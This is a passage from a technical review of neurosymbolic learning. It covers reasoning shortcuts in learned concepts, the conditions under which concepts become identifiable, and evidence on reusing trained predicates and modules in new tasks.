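The study did not test a network trained on one task on another, so it has no measured score for reuse. For the three-pair sums, though, we can work out the result by arithmetic. The only wrong reading that fits these sums is the earlier shortcut, with 3 read as 4. A network that learned this reading would give 0 × 2 = 1 and 1 × 3 = 0 if it were reused for multiplication.

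The last experiment used real dashcam images from BDD-OIA, a driving dataset with 16,000 training frames. The system chose among four actions using 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a red light or an obstacle in the left lane. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts when trained on actions alone. Adding concept labels raised its concept score to 60.5 but lowered its action score to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by action score would therefore pick the one with the lower concept score.

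Shortcuts probably don't explain all of the low concept score. A network trained only on concept labels reached just 60.3, so many of these concepts are hard to recognise even with labels. The gain of about 21 points from concept labels is a better estimate of how much answer-only training lowers the score. For certain actions, the network trained without concept labels gave the same combination of concepts for every scene, which is more direct evidence of shortcuts. The researchers didn't test the ambulance example, which was only an illustration.

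### How common the problem is

Later work has found shortcuts in more tasks, but it doesn't give a reliable rate. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues cite nine studies from 2018 to 2024 in which systems trained in the standard way learned shortcuts. One of these studies introduced rsbench, a collection of test tasks that includes autonomous driving. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts occur naturally in the field's benchmarks, but say it is hard to gauge how often they occur in real applications. Several of the nine studies set out to investigate shortcuts, so the nine are unlikely to be a representative sample.

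Shortcuts also do no harm to someone who only needs correct answers on the original task. According to the overview, these answers can be as accurate as those of a system with correct concepts, and they still obey the rules. Shortcuts cause harm when someone reuses the concepts or relies on them to explain a decision. For example, a car might correctly stop for a pedestrian but report that it stopped for a red light.

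### How shortcuts differ from distribution shift

A network that has learned a reasoning shortcut can fail on the same images it saw in training, with the same weights, when the rule changes. The digit network that reads both 0 and 2 as 1 gets 0 + 2 right but 0 × 2 wrong on the same pair of images. Its concepts were already wrong during training, but the errors cancelled out in the sums. In ordinary distribution shift, the inputs change instead. For example, a network that learned to recognise cups in daylight may fail under a lamp.

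Reasoning shortcuts also differ from the better-known shortcuts in image classification, such as a network that diagnoses a disease from text printed on an X-ray. That network relies on a correlation in its training data, so training it on data without the correlation would remove the problem. In the parity and addition experiments, the shortcuts remained even though the training data included every possible combination.

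The two problems can still overlap. The shortcuts in the 16-pair task exist because most digit pairs were missing from training. The overview's formal definition also covers a network that is correct on every combination in its training data but wrong on one missing from that data, such as a pedestrian and a red light together. That failure is a kind of distribution shift, and training on the missing combination would help.

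### Whether detailed rules can fix the meaning

According to Marconato, Teso and Passerini, the consensus in the field is that the rules make the network learn good concepts and that any bad concepts are an artifact of training. One might similarly expect shortcuts to disappear if the rules were detailed enough.

Their own experiment is strong evidence against that view. In a three-bit parity task, they gave the network the bits themselves, so it had nothing difficult to recognise and could have learned the right concepts by copying its input. The parity rule was also complete and correct, yet the network still learned the wrong bits. Four combinations of bits give each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 relabellings fit the rule, and only one is intended.

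If a network can learn any relabelling and sees every combination in training, the answers generally determine the concepts only if each answer comes from exactly one combination. Even detailed rules rarely achieve this, because there are usually far more combinations than answers. In the driving experiment, for example, the rules exclude contradictions such as a clear road with an obstacle on it, but by the 2023 study's count they still allow 280 combinations that mean "stop". Across all four actions, about 10⁹⁰³ relabellings preserve every answer.

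Extra rules do help when they make the answers depend on a distinction that the old rules ignored. If the car's training had included emergencies, with labels for the correct action, the 27 relabellings would have dropped to four. All four identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the answer under either rule.

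## What must training contain for the intended meaning to be the only solution?

A developer can count the shortcuts that a task allows. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave a formula that goes through every relabelling a that the network could learn and counts those that give the right answer for every combination c in the training data:

$$\text{readings that fit} = \sum_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[\, b(a(c)) = b(c)\ \text{for every } c \text{ in training} \,\big]$$

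The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The intended reading always fits, so the answers determine what the concepts mean only if the count is exactly one. A developer can lower the count by changing the rules b, by adding combinations to the training data, or by choosing a network that can learn fewer relabellings, which shrinks the set A. An extra term in the loss can also exclude relabellings that give the right answers. The formula assumes that every image shows its concepts unambiguously and that every combination leads to a single answer.

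### Asking more about the same pairs

Suppose the training data contain only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, and one network reads each digit separately. It can read 4 as any of the ten digits if it reads 5 as the rest of the 9. It can read 3 as anything from 0 to 5 if it reads 2 as the rest of the 5. That makes 60 readings, and further questions about the same two pairs reduce the number:

| Training labels | Readings that fit |
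|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The comparison still lets the network read 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. The product determines which two digits are in each pair but not their order. A network that swaps 4 with 5 gets both the sum and the product right, although Marconato and colleagues, who use these pairs in their 2026 overview, conclude that the two together leave only the intended reading. The earlier experiment on sums and products did have only one solution, because its training pairs had digits in common.

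A new task therefore helps only if some wrong reading that fits the old task gives wrong answers on the new one. Tasks with the same symmetry as the old one don't help. The overview describes a reinforcement learning agent that has to reach a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can learn this task with the two names swapped, but the swap can do harm in other tasks that use the same concepts. A task that required the pickaxe first would distinguish the two concepts, provided the agent tried both orders during training.

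### Adding pairs and sharing a network

The earlier training set of 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 fits two readings. Adding 1 + 2 = 3 leaves only the intended one. The three sums total 6 and include each digit twice, so the readings of 0, 1 and 2 must add up to 3. Subtracting each sum from 3 then gives the reading of the digit missing from that sum.

This calculation assumes that the same network reads both positions. Other designs leave more room for error on the same three sums:

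| Design | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| One network takes both digits together | 24 |
| Each position has its own network | 2 |
| The same network reads both positions | 1 |

A network that takes both digits together can output any two digits with the right sum, which gives 2 × 3 × 4 possibilities. With a separate network for each position, the left one can read every digit one too high while the right one reads every digit one too low. The sums are still correct, and both networks can output valid digits because the left one receives only 0 and 1 and the right one only 1 and 2. Training on each pair in both orders would rule out this error, because the right network would then have to read a 0 as −1.

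Using one predicate twice within a task therefore restricts what it can mean, as well as saving labels. `lunch_packed` uses `inside` for both the sandwich and the apple, so `inside` has to give the right result for both.

### Reducing the 27 readings of the driving rule

For the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", 27 readings fit even when all four combinations of the two concepts appear in training. Here is how many remain after various changes:

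| Change to the training | Readings left | What the count assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Label both concepts in pedestrian-only scenes | 9 | The network learns the labels for all such scenes, not just the labelled images |
| Label the pedestrian concept in all scenes | 4 | The same |
| Add a task whose answer depends on the pedestrian alone | 4 | All four combinations appear in the new task |
| Penalise merged combinations | 6 | The penalty keeps all four combinations distinct |
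| Add both the task and the penalty | 2 | Both conditions hold |
| Compute each concept only from its own object | 1 | All four combinations appear, and neither input gives away the other object |

The added task could be deciding whether to sound a warning for pedestrians. Its answers are equivalent to pedestrian labels, so they leave the same four readings. If the answers come only from streets without red lights, 18 readings remain, because the added task doesn't constrain the scenes at red lights.

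The usual way to penalise merged combinations is reconstruction, which trains the system to redraw its input from the concepts. A network that outputs "red light" for every stop scene can't redraw the pedestrian, but one that swaps pedestrians and red lights can redraw both if the part that redraws the input learns the same swap. Four of the six remaining readings still miss a pedestrian in some scene, so the ambulance that reuses the concepts is not safe.

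Computing each concept from its own object can make the intended meaning the only solution without a second task. If the pedestrian network sees only the crossing and the red-light network sees only the traffic light, every wrong reading gives a wrong action in at least one of the four combinations of pedestrian present or absent and light red or green. But if pedestrians appear only at red lights in training, a pedestrian network that never detects them also fits the training data, because the red light is always enough reason to stop.

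Separating the inputs is harder for relations. `cups_stored` also has 27 readings with one cup, but a network for `inside` needs the cupboard as input as well as the cup, and that input shows whether the door is open. Even if the network for `open` receives only the door, five readings remain. In four of them, `open` is right and `inside` is right for closed cupboards, but `inside` can output anything when the cupboard is open. Ruling out those errors would require a training task whose answer depends on whether a cup is inside an open cupboard.

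### When the answers are enough

Concepts are identifiable if every network that fits the training answers as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. According to Marconato and colleagues, Bortolotti and colleagues proved in 2025 that a count of one guarantees this if the formula's own assumptions hold, the rules are correct, and the network reaches the best possible score on unlimited data. The system's confidence in its answer must also fall when it divides its probability between combinations with different answers. Otherwise, a network could avoid every definite shortcut and still learn a mixture of wrong concepts. DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and some versions of fuzzy logic meet this last condition.

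The guarantee covers only the kinds of image that appear in training. Under the theorem, the earlier network that detects "not on the table" counts as correct, even though it misclassifies a cup on the windowsill. A count of one therefore rules out reasoning shortcuts within the training task but does not show that a predicate will transfer.

Real training data are limited, so it also matters how quickly errors in the concepts show up as errors in the answers. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth studied this in 2023 for tasks in which one network reads k inputs. According to the overview, their condition is that giving all k inputs the same value must produce a different answer for each value. Addition satisfies it because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on have different sums. "Are these two bits different?" doesn't, because the answer is "no" for both 0, 0 and 1, 1. In the kitchen, "both items are packed" satisfies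 the condition, but "exactly one item is packed" doesn't.

If the condition holds, driving the answer error towards zero also drives the concept error towards zero. If it fails, a network can answer perfectly and get every concept wrong. The guarantee also depends on the training data, although the overview states the condition only in terms of the rule. Addition satisfies the condition, but training on only the sums 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 allows a shortcut, so the data must also include examples with repeated values, such as 1 + 1.

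The number of examples in the guarantee grows quickly with the number of inputs, k. This is because the condition ensures a wrong answer only when the network misreads all k inputs in the same way, which becomes rare as k grows. Reducing the permitted concept error by a factor of ten multiplies the number of examples by at least 100 with two inputs and by 1,000 with three. These numbers are upper limits on the data needed, so a particular task may require much less.

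Even when only one reading fits, some values are harder to learn than others. Tsamoura and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a rule that returns the larger of two digits. If the digits are drawn evenly, only one pair in a hundred has the answer 0, and the network learns 9 more easily than 0. This happens even though an answer of 0 means both digits are 0, while 19 different pairs give the answer 9.

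A 2024 result by Yang and colleagues sounds more discouraging. It uses the average number of concept combinations that a training answer excludes. In the driving task, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so the average is 2 if half the images show each answer. The maximum is 3, reached when every answer identifies its combination. According to the theorem, if the average is below the maximum and the network can learn any function, some network has perfect answers and an unlimited loss on the concepts.

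The concept loss has no upper limit because it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true concepts, which grows without bound as that probability approaches zero. A network could therefore have an enormous loss just from misreading one kind of scene with near certainty. The theorem shows that good answers alone can't guarantee a general bound on the concept loss, but it doesn't show that training will find such a network. In 2025, He and Li gave a more graded result, in which the eventual concept error depends on how much the readings that fit the data disagree. A developer may therefore be able to trust a concept on which all those readings agree, even if other concepts in the task are ambiguous.

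All of this assumes that people wrote the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues found that a system that also learns the rules has far more ways to get the answers right for the wrong reasons, since an error in a concept and an error in a rule can cancel out. Concept labels helped these systems but didn't always lead them to the correct rules.

### Checking the constraints before training

When the rules are explicit, a developer can look for shortcuts before training any network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver assigns concept names to the network's outputs so that the task's conditions hold. The solver checks that the intended assignment satisfies the conditions, excludes it and searches for another that does. If an exhaustive search finds none,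 the task has no shortcuts.

Most of the theory assumes that no two outputs share a name. Under this assumption, if a task has no shortcuts, swapping any two names must break a condition. But a task can meet this requirement and still have shortcuts. Suppose three outputs must follow each other in a cycle, so that 1 comes after 0, 2 after 1, and 0 after 2. The intended naming is (0, 1, 2). Every swap of two names breaks the cycle, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) both satisfy it. Checking only whether pairs of concepts can be swapped would miss these shortcuts.

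Takemura and colleagues also prove that ruling out shortcuts is hard in general. One alternative naming, which is easy to check, is enough to show that a shortcut exists. Showing that there is none is coNP-complete, so no known efficient method works for every task. Counting the shortcuts is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and finding the smallest set of extra constraints that removes them is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, and on eight benchmark tasks the searches took about half a second or less, although the solver stopped after 10,000 alternatives.

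On the addition task that never mixes even and odd digits, the solver found 35 shortcuts, which together with the intended reading make up the 36 solutions that the task's equations give. Requiring every digit to have a different name left one shortcut on this task and none on two others. But these smaller counts leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. The networks in the earlier experiment used three names for all ten digits, so a developer can rely on the smaller counts only if something in the training prevents such merging.

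A few concept labels can be enough to remove the ambiguity. In one example, four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the only conditions are that the first and last add up to 3 and that the middle two also add up to 3. Eight namings meet these conditions. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves two namings, and one more label decides between them. With r names and k shortcuts, at least log_r(k + 1) labels are necessary, and one label for each output whose name is in doubt is always sufficient.

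How much this saves depends on the task. Takemura and colleagues tested an automatic repair that adds one intended name at a time. The four tasks with digits needed one or two names. BDD-OIA, the dashcam task, needed all 21, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. They built its constraints from a few synthetic examples, so it might need fewer with the full training data. On a related driving task, also with 21 outputs, the repair did not succeed within 100 rounds, which they consider consistent with the NP-hardness result. But that result concerns finding the smallest repair, and fixing all 21 names would always work, so the failure more likely comes from the implementation.

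### What the remedies cost

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy, and it raised the concept score by about 21 points in the BDD-OIA experiment. In the worst case, a flexible network needs labels for every combination of concepts, because it can learn the labelled combinations correctly and misread the others. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, although the rules exclude some of them. Separate inputs reduce the number of labels needed, because a label for a pedestrian then applies whatever the traffic light shows. A vision-language model could supply labels with little effort, but Marconato and colleagues warn that such models misidentify even some basic concepts.

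With prototypes, a developer labels only a handful of examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from the average of each group. Andolfi and Giunchiglia showed in 2025 that one labelled example per concept can exclude as many definite shortcuts as full labelling, provided that the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation. This condition is plausible for handwritten digits but less obvious for `inside`, where a cup in a cupboard may look more like a cup beside the cupboard than like a sock in a washing machine.

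Training on several tasks requires answers for each task, and someone has to find tasks that separate the right concepts. The overview describes how to construct such tasks efficiently as an open problem. Sometimes the developer can add a rule instead. For example, a rule that a light can't be red and green at once exposes a network that labels pedestrians as red lights, if training includes pedestrians crossing while the light is green. But the rule doesn't expose a network that labels red lights as pedestrians, because that network never reports a red light. A developer can't edit the rule of addition in this way, because any change would make it a different operation.

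Remedies that need no extra labels mostly prevent merging. Reconstruction works on digits, but redrawing a whole street from a list of concepts is impractical without more information about where the objects are. Contrastive learning trains the network to assign the same concepts to altered versions of one image and different concepts to different images. It is easier to train than reconstruction, but the alterations must not change the concept. For example, mirroring an image would reverse "left of", and cropping it might cut out the cupboard that a cup is in. Different images can also share a concept value, and they often do when the predicate is yes-or-no.

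An entropy term encourages the network to use all the concept values instead of a few. Adding one takes almost no extra effort, but it can't rule out a network that swaps two equally common concepts, because that network spreads its outputs as evenly as a correct one. Nobody has proved that the term reduces the number of shortcuts. Smoothing stops the network from being certain about any concept. This excludes shortcuts that predict concepts with certainty, but still allows mixtures of them. Smoothing also conflicts with concept labels, which train the network to be certain.

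There is little evidence on these remedies outside small synthetic tasks. None of the ten strategies compared in the overview prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, and most had not been tested on it. Edited rules, smoothing and contrastive learning had not been tested on any of the benchmarks the overview lists. When later tasks must distinguish concepts such as pedestrians and red lights, Marconato and colleagues recommend labelling those concepts directly and, where suitable tasks exist, training on several at once. This requires the developer to know in advance which distinctions later tasks will need.

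## Do trained predicates work in new tasks without retraining?

Trained predicates have worked in new tasks without retraining, but mostly in tests that kept much of the original setting. Researchers have changed the goal, the rule, the kind of object or the number of objects, usually one or two at a time. The most ambitious transfer, from videos of people to a working robot, is the only one without a measured success rate.

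### New goals in the same environment

The smallest change of task is a new goal in a familiar environment. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* tests this in small simulated worlds. The agent plans with a world model, which is a learned model of its environment. The internal state of such a model is normally a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. A small added network predicts named properties from that state. In a grid world, the properties are the agent's column and row, which work like a predicate at(agent, square).

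The reward depends only on these properties:

$$p(r \mid \text{state}) = \sum_s p(r \mid s)\; p(s \mid \text{state})$$

Here r is the reward and s is a possible value of the properties. The user writes the first factor, and the network outputs the second. If the goal is column 6, row 2, the probability of a reward is the probability of column 6 times the probability of row 2. To move the goal to column 2, row 6, the user replaces the first factor, and the model multiplies the probabilities of column 2 and row 6, which the network already outputs.

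The method assumes that the environment works the same way in every task. It also requires every reward, old or new, to depend only on properties that the user lists. In the grid world, the list doesn't include the agent's direction, so nobody could write the goal "stop on this square facing north".

The five environments were two sizes of a four-room grid seen from above, two sizes of a 3D version seen from the agent's own viewpoint, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. In the four-room worlds, the agent trained to reach the centre of one room and then had to reach the centre of the opposite room. In Sokoban, it had to push the boxes to new targets.

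The researchers compared three levels of supervision. Under full supervision, the network received the true properties of every state the agent visited. Under partial supervision, it received them only in selected states, such as the centres of the four rooms. Without supervision, it learned only from the reward and the agent's ordinary observations.

For the planning test, they swapped in the new reward and let a planner search ahead in the learned model, with no further training. The harder challenges started the agent farther from its goal or required it to move more boxes. Adding up the results for each difficulty gives these successes:

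| Supervision | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42 of 45 | 37 of 45 | 23 of 45 | 102 of 135 (75.6%) |
| Partial | 39 of 45 | 33 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 94 of 135 (69.6%) |

The same planner succeeded 79.3% of the time with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, so most of the failures come from the planner's limited search. Under full supervision, errors in the learned model lowered the success rate by only about 4 percentage points, which is good evidence that the properties kept their meaning under the new goal. The difference between full and partial supervision is less certain, because it amounts to eight episodes and each environment had only three trained models per version.

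The test of partial supervision was also easier than the name suggests, because the labels had already fixed the meaning of the states that the new reward depended on. These states were the centre of the opposite room, which was the new goal, and, in Sokoban, the new box targets. The paper acknowledges that partial labels limit transfer to goals among the labelled states. It also warns that the network may start to predict labelled states everywhere, which would produce false rewards after a swap, and suggests an entropy term to discourage this.

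The unsupervised version could not use a swapped reward. In the smaller grid, whose rooms have nine squares each, the training reward is different for one square, the goal, and the same for the other 35. The network can therefore label any of those 35 as any square except the goal and still predict every reward correctly. With this reasoning shortcut, a new reward written for column 2, row 6 could reward the agent for standing on a different square.

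In a second experiment, the researchers therefore gave the unsupervised version more help. They relabelled its recorded experience with the new task's rewards and trained a new reward predictor and a new policy. The supervised versions needed only a new policy, which they learned entirely within the model's own predictions. The unsupervised version then adapted in four of the five environments. DreamerV3, the conventional world model on which the system builds, had the same relabelled experience but adapted only in the smaller grid, and only when the whole model kept learning. Building the model around symbols seems to have made relearning easier even when the symbols' meanings did not transfer.

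### New rules and new objects in a robot's images

Ye and colleagues tested reuse on photographs of a real robot. Their system, NEUPRO, uses a pretrained object detector, Grounding DINO. A small network takes the detector's features for each object and outputs probabilities for atoms such as holding(robot, scissors). Written safety rules combine these atoms. The training labels indicate only whether an image satisfies each relevant rule.

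The REASON dataset, collected for this work, has seven tasks: Occlusion, Cabinet, Near, Above, Collision, Close and Pointing. NEUPRO's accuracy in judging whether a scene was safe ranged from 0.92 on Pointing to 1.00 on four of the tasks, and was 0.92 on all seven together. The better of two vision-language models, both given the images without any training on them, reached 0.55 on the seven tasks together.

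The joint accuracy, 0.92, is lower than expected from the separate accuracies, which average 0.98. Pooling the same judgements could give 0.92 only if nearly all the images came from Pointing. Either sharing predicates across all the rules in one network reduced accuracy by 6 points, or the joint test was stricter.

The joint test contains the tasks used in training, so it doesn't measure transfer. Ye and colleagues tested transfer to new objects and to new tasks separately, and they report that accuracy remained high in both tests. For new tasks, they compared a predicate trained on another task with one trained on the target task. This comparison is especially informative because the second predicate's accuracy shows how accurate a predicate can be on the target task.

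There is less evidence about individual predicates. Ye and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight predicates on five test images each. A predicate that is right on 80% of images has about a one-in-three chance of getting all five right. An image can contain several atoms to score, but they all share the same lighting and camera position.

Ye and colleagues conclude that NEUPRO learned reusable representations instead of visual shortcuts tied to one task. The task-level test is evidence only against shortcuts that would cause errors under the new rule. Another of their experiments shows how a high score can leave a predicate untested. In it, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe but holding a towel there is safe, and NEUPRO scored 1.00 on both hard and soft objects. If the rule is "unsafe if the object is hard and above the laptop", it gives "safe" for the towel whatever the network outputs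 for above(towel, laptop), because background knowledge lists the towel as soft. A later rule against covering a laptop with a towel would depend on that output.

People also wrote the rules for every task, including the new ones, so they had already decided that each new task needed the same predicate as the old one. The experiment doesn't test whether a system could make that decision itself.

The detector also stayed the same, which probably helps explain why the predicates transferred to new objects. If Grounding DINO represents a bowl much as it represents a cup, a network trained on cups can easily handle bowls. Replacing the detector would probably require retraining the predicates, because the small network would receive different features from the ones it was trained on.

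### From videos of people to a robot

Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, trained classifiers for 35 predicates on videos of people handling everyday objects, then used the classifiers on a robot without retraining them.

They obtained labels for the predicates from the names of the actions, using a written definition of what must be true before and after each action. For example, when someone picks up a cup, the cup is not in the hand in the image from before the action and is in the hand in the image from after it. On average, an action determines about 37 of the 151 possible atoms, and the training loss ignores the rest. They estimate that an expert would need about four working days to write the definitions, compared with 690 to label an equivalent amount by hand across 132,853 videos. This is a form of concept supervision, although it covers only some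 atoms and only the moments before and after an action.

On test videos, the classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1 when the researchers pooled all the atoms. The best version averaged only 0.65 across the 35 predicates. The predicate "in" scored 0.89, "on" scored 0.62 and "far" scored 0.16. The pooled score is higher because common predicates such as "touching" dominate it, so a predicate's own score is a better guide to whether to reuse it.

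These scores cover only the atoms that the actions determine, because nobody had labelled the others. To check the rest, Migimatsu and Bohg used a simulated grid world in which they knew the value of every atom. Classifiers trained on partial labels reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 1.00 for classifiers trained on full labels, and ten times as much data closed the gap. But most of each grid-world scene was random, which removes many of the coincidences found in real videos. For example, an object that has just gone into a box often has a hand next to it. A classifier for "in" could learn to rely on the hand, and the grid-world test would not reveal it.

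In the robot test, the robot had to clear fruit off a table and put it in suitable containers. Its gripper replaced the human hand, the camera and room were new, and a different object detector located the objects. The predicates and action definitions stayed the same. The system updated its predictions ten times a second, so the planner could choose another action if one failed.

Migimatsu and Bohg presented this as a demonstration and gave no success rate, so it shows that such a transfer can work but not how often. They caution that predicates learned from a large general dataset may not suit a specialised task where accuracy is critical. For those tasks, they recommend using their labelling method on new data, which means retraining.

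### More objects than in training

The same network can evaluate a predicate for the third platform in a scene as well as for the first. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this lets a robot solve larger tasks than any it has seen. The paper's system, IVNTR, also has to invent most of the predicates its planner needs. It starts with only demonstrations, a list of actions, the predicates that state the goal and those that never change during a task.

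IVNTR first guesses how each action affects an unknown predicate. It might guess, for example, that the action Gaze makes the predicate true and every other action leaves it unchanged. The guess supplies training labels, since the predicate must then be false before each Gaze and true after it. If no network can fit these labels, the guess was probably wrong. For example, a guess that both Gaze and Grasp make the predicate true would produce contradictory labels. Grasp comes directly after Gaze in the demonstrations, so in the state between them the predicate would have to be true because Gaze has just happened and false because Grasp is about to happen. IVNTR uses the network's high error on such a guess to direct the search towards others. From the remaining predicates, it keeps a set that lets a planner reproduce the demonstrations efficiently.

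Li and colleagues compared success on tasks of the training size with success on larger ones, in six simulated domains:

| Domain | Training tasks | Larger tasks | Success, training size | Success, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 2 satellites, 2 targets | 3 of each | 99.2% | 93.2% |
| Blocks | 4–5 blocks | 6–7 blocks | 100.0% | 82.0% |
| Measure-Mul | 2–3 people | 4 people | 90.0% | 88.4% |
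| Climb-Measure | 0–1 platforms | 2 platforms | 91.6% | 65.6% |
| Climb-Transport | 0–1 platforms | 2 platforms | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Engrave | 3–4 blocks | 5–6 blocks | 98.4% | 79.2% |

IVNTR averaged 77% on the larger tasks. No other learning method in the comparison exceeded 35% in any domain on these tasks. Hand-designed planners averaged 94%, so the invented predicates, together with the rest of what IVNTR learns from them, still perform well below hand-designed planners.

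The "unseen tasks" in this experiment are larger versions of familiar ones. A robot that learned to carry an object using one platform has to do the same using two platforms. This can require a longer plan with actions in a new order, but the actions and the type of goal don't change.

Li and colleagues also tested IVNTR in two of the domains on a real four-legged robot with an arm, using predicates learned in simulation. It succeeded in 78% of attempts at Climb-Measure and 55% at Climb-Transport, compared with 83% and 59% for the hand-designed planners. The predicates take the positions and orientations of objects as input, so differences between simulated and real images did not affect them directly. Most failures came from perception and localisation errors. In Climb-Transport, for instance, the most common failure was dropping the object just outside the container.

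### When reuse failed

Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) report the clearest failures in *XLOG*, a technical whitepaper from the company Brainyblaze Dynamics about its logic programming engine. They used the CAVIAR recordings of people meeting and moving about to train a small network, close_nn, to judge from two people's coordinates whether they are close. The network never received a label for distance, and learned only from whether the rules that used it gave the right answer about who was meeting. The system also had to find those rules, and it settled on two: people are meeting if they are close and both active, or close and both inactive.

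Across three test splits, rules with close_nn had an average F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the same rules with a hand-set distance threshold. The whole gain came from one split, and the scores on the other two were identical. These results are better evidence that close_nn could replace the threshold in this task than that it improved on it.

Dubrovin and colleagues then changed the question from whether two people are meeting to when a meeting starts. A meeting now continues until a rule ends it or the two people are no longer visible together. The system scored 0.73 with a threshold set by hand but only 0.0011 with close_nn, which corresponds to one correct frame out of 1,833.

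They attribute this failure to how the system selects rules. It accepts a rule only if the rule explains enough starts that earlier rules missed, and each training set contains only a handful of starts. The rule with close_nn explained fewer of these starts than the rule with the threshold, so the system rejected it in nine of ten runs. In the remaining run, every pair the accepted rule picked out was truly close, but it picked out only 27% of the close pairs.

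Dubrovin and colleagues conclude from this that the network had learned closeness. The numbers would also fit a narrower predicate, such as "very close". The rule also required both people to be active, which by itself would make it miss some close pairs, so the 27% isn't enough to determine which predicate the network learned. Either way, close_nn could replace the threshold for one question but not the other, even though both questions were about the same word, people and recordings.

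The researchers describe a separate result, which concerns a rule, as a failure of transfer. The standard version of CAVIAR repeats some scenes in both the training and the test data, and one video accounts for 855 duplicated frames. When they regrouped the recordings so that no scene appeared in both sets and went back to the threshold set by hand, the score for meetings fell to zero.

The score was zero because one group of related scenes contains 1,323 of the 1,812 frames with meetings. The system learned from those scenes that two people who are close and inactive are meeting, and that rule matched none of the 489 meeting frames in the other scenes. The meaning of "close" hadn't changed, since the system still computed it from coordinates in the same way. People in the other scenes were doing something else when they met. A developer who saw only the zero might retrain the predicate,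 which would not help. The regrouping also shows that the earlier score of 0.83, which comes from the standard splits, isn't good evidence that close_nn works in scenes it has never seen.

### What stayed fixed

These results are hard to rank by success rate, because the tests demanded such different things of the predicates.

| Test | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| World models | The goal | Properties, environment, type of camera view |
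| NEUPRO, object level | Object instances or categories | Vocabulary, detector, dataset |
| NEUPRO, task level | The rule and the scenes | Vocabulary, detector, dataset |
| Human videos to robot | Camera, room, detector, hand | Vocabulary, definitions of actions |
| IVNTR, simulation | Number of objects, length of plan | Vocabulary, actions, type of goal, input format |
| IVNTR, real robot | The same, and simulation to reality | Vocabulary, actions, type of goal, input format |
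| close_nn | The question about meetings | Recordings, coordinates as input |

The vocabulary stayed the same in the successful tests, as it had to, because a predicate can transfer only to a task that can be stated with it. The success rates therefore cover only tasks that already fit the vocabulary, and exclude any that had to be abandoned or reworded because the right predicate was missing.

In the world-model and IVNTR simulations, actions also had the same effects in training and in the test. This consistency matters less for a predicate that only judges an image. A good "inside" predicate should still work if the cupboard door becomes stiff, although the robot's plan for opening it might fail. A single success rate for the robot would not distinguish failures of the predicate from failures of the plan.

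Only the move from human videos to a robot clearly changed both the camera and the detector, and it has no reported success rate. NEUPRO's dataset includes several viewpoints, but its tests stay within that dataset. Going from cups_stored to washer_emptied would also involve several changes at once, and a predicate that stays accurate after each change alone may not stay accurate after all of them together. For example, a network might recognise a sock in a familiar drawer and a cup in an unfamiliar drum, but miss a sock in that drum.

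### Useful predicates with unclear meanings

A predicate can help a robot succeed in new tasks without having the meaning a person would give it. IVNTR's predicates appear in the plan and also let the robot check whether each action has worked. When Li and colleagues turned off those checks, success on the larger Satellites tasks fell from 93.2% to 16.8%. But the predicates have labels such as P1 and P2 instead of descriptive names, so they have no stated meaning that planning success could confirm.

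Matching a person's intentions doesn't always make a predicate more useful. Li and colleagues replaced IVNTR's guesses about predicate effects with the effects of human-designed predicates. On the larger Blocks tasks, the success rate was 62.8% with the human-designed effects and 82.0% with IVNTR's own. The difference was smaller in Climb-Measure, at 61.2% versus 65.6%. A developer who selects predicates only by planning success could therefore end up with ones that are harder to understand.

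Only a predicate's own output can show whether it matches its name. Ye and colleagues, and Migimatsu and Bohg, scored individual predicates against labels, so their results are direct evidence of this, within the limits of those labels. The world-model study trained its properties on true values, but its main transfer results are success rates, which reveal an error in a property only when the error changes what the agent does.

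One of the predicates IVNTR invented for Climb-Transport shows the risk of guessing a predicate's meaning from its success. In this domain, the robot moves platforms with its hand, climbs onto one to grasp an object and drops the object into a container. The predicate P1_1(robot) must be true before the robot picks up a platform or grasps the object, and grasping the object makes it false. A developer might reasonably name it hand_empty.

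The effects that Li and colleagues list don't fit that name. P1_1 stays true when the robot picks up a platform, although its hand is then full. Dropping an object doesn't make P1_1 true again, although the hand is then empty. A better name would be nothing_grasped_yet. The difference doesn't matter in their tasks, because each one ends when the robot drops its single object into the container. If a new task required the robot to deliver two objects one after the other, the planner would find no solution, because grasping the second object requires P1_1 to be true and no action can make it true again after the first grasp.

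## Do modules keep their roles when they are rearranged?

Modules trained together using only final answers often don't do the jobs their names suggest, even when the system answers well with the modules rearranged. Most of the evidence comes from visual question answering, where one design builds a new network for each question from a shared set of small modules.

### From a question to a network

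Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, introduced this design. Each module is a small network for one step, such as locating dogs. A grammar parser turns the question into a layout, which specifies the modules and their connections. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the layout is:

```
measure[is]( combine[and]( attend[red],
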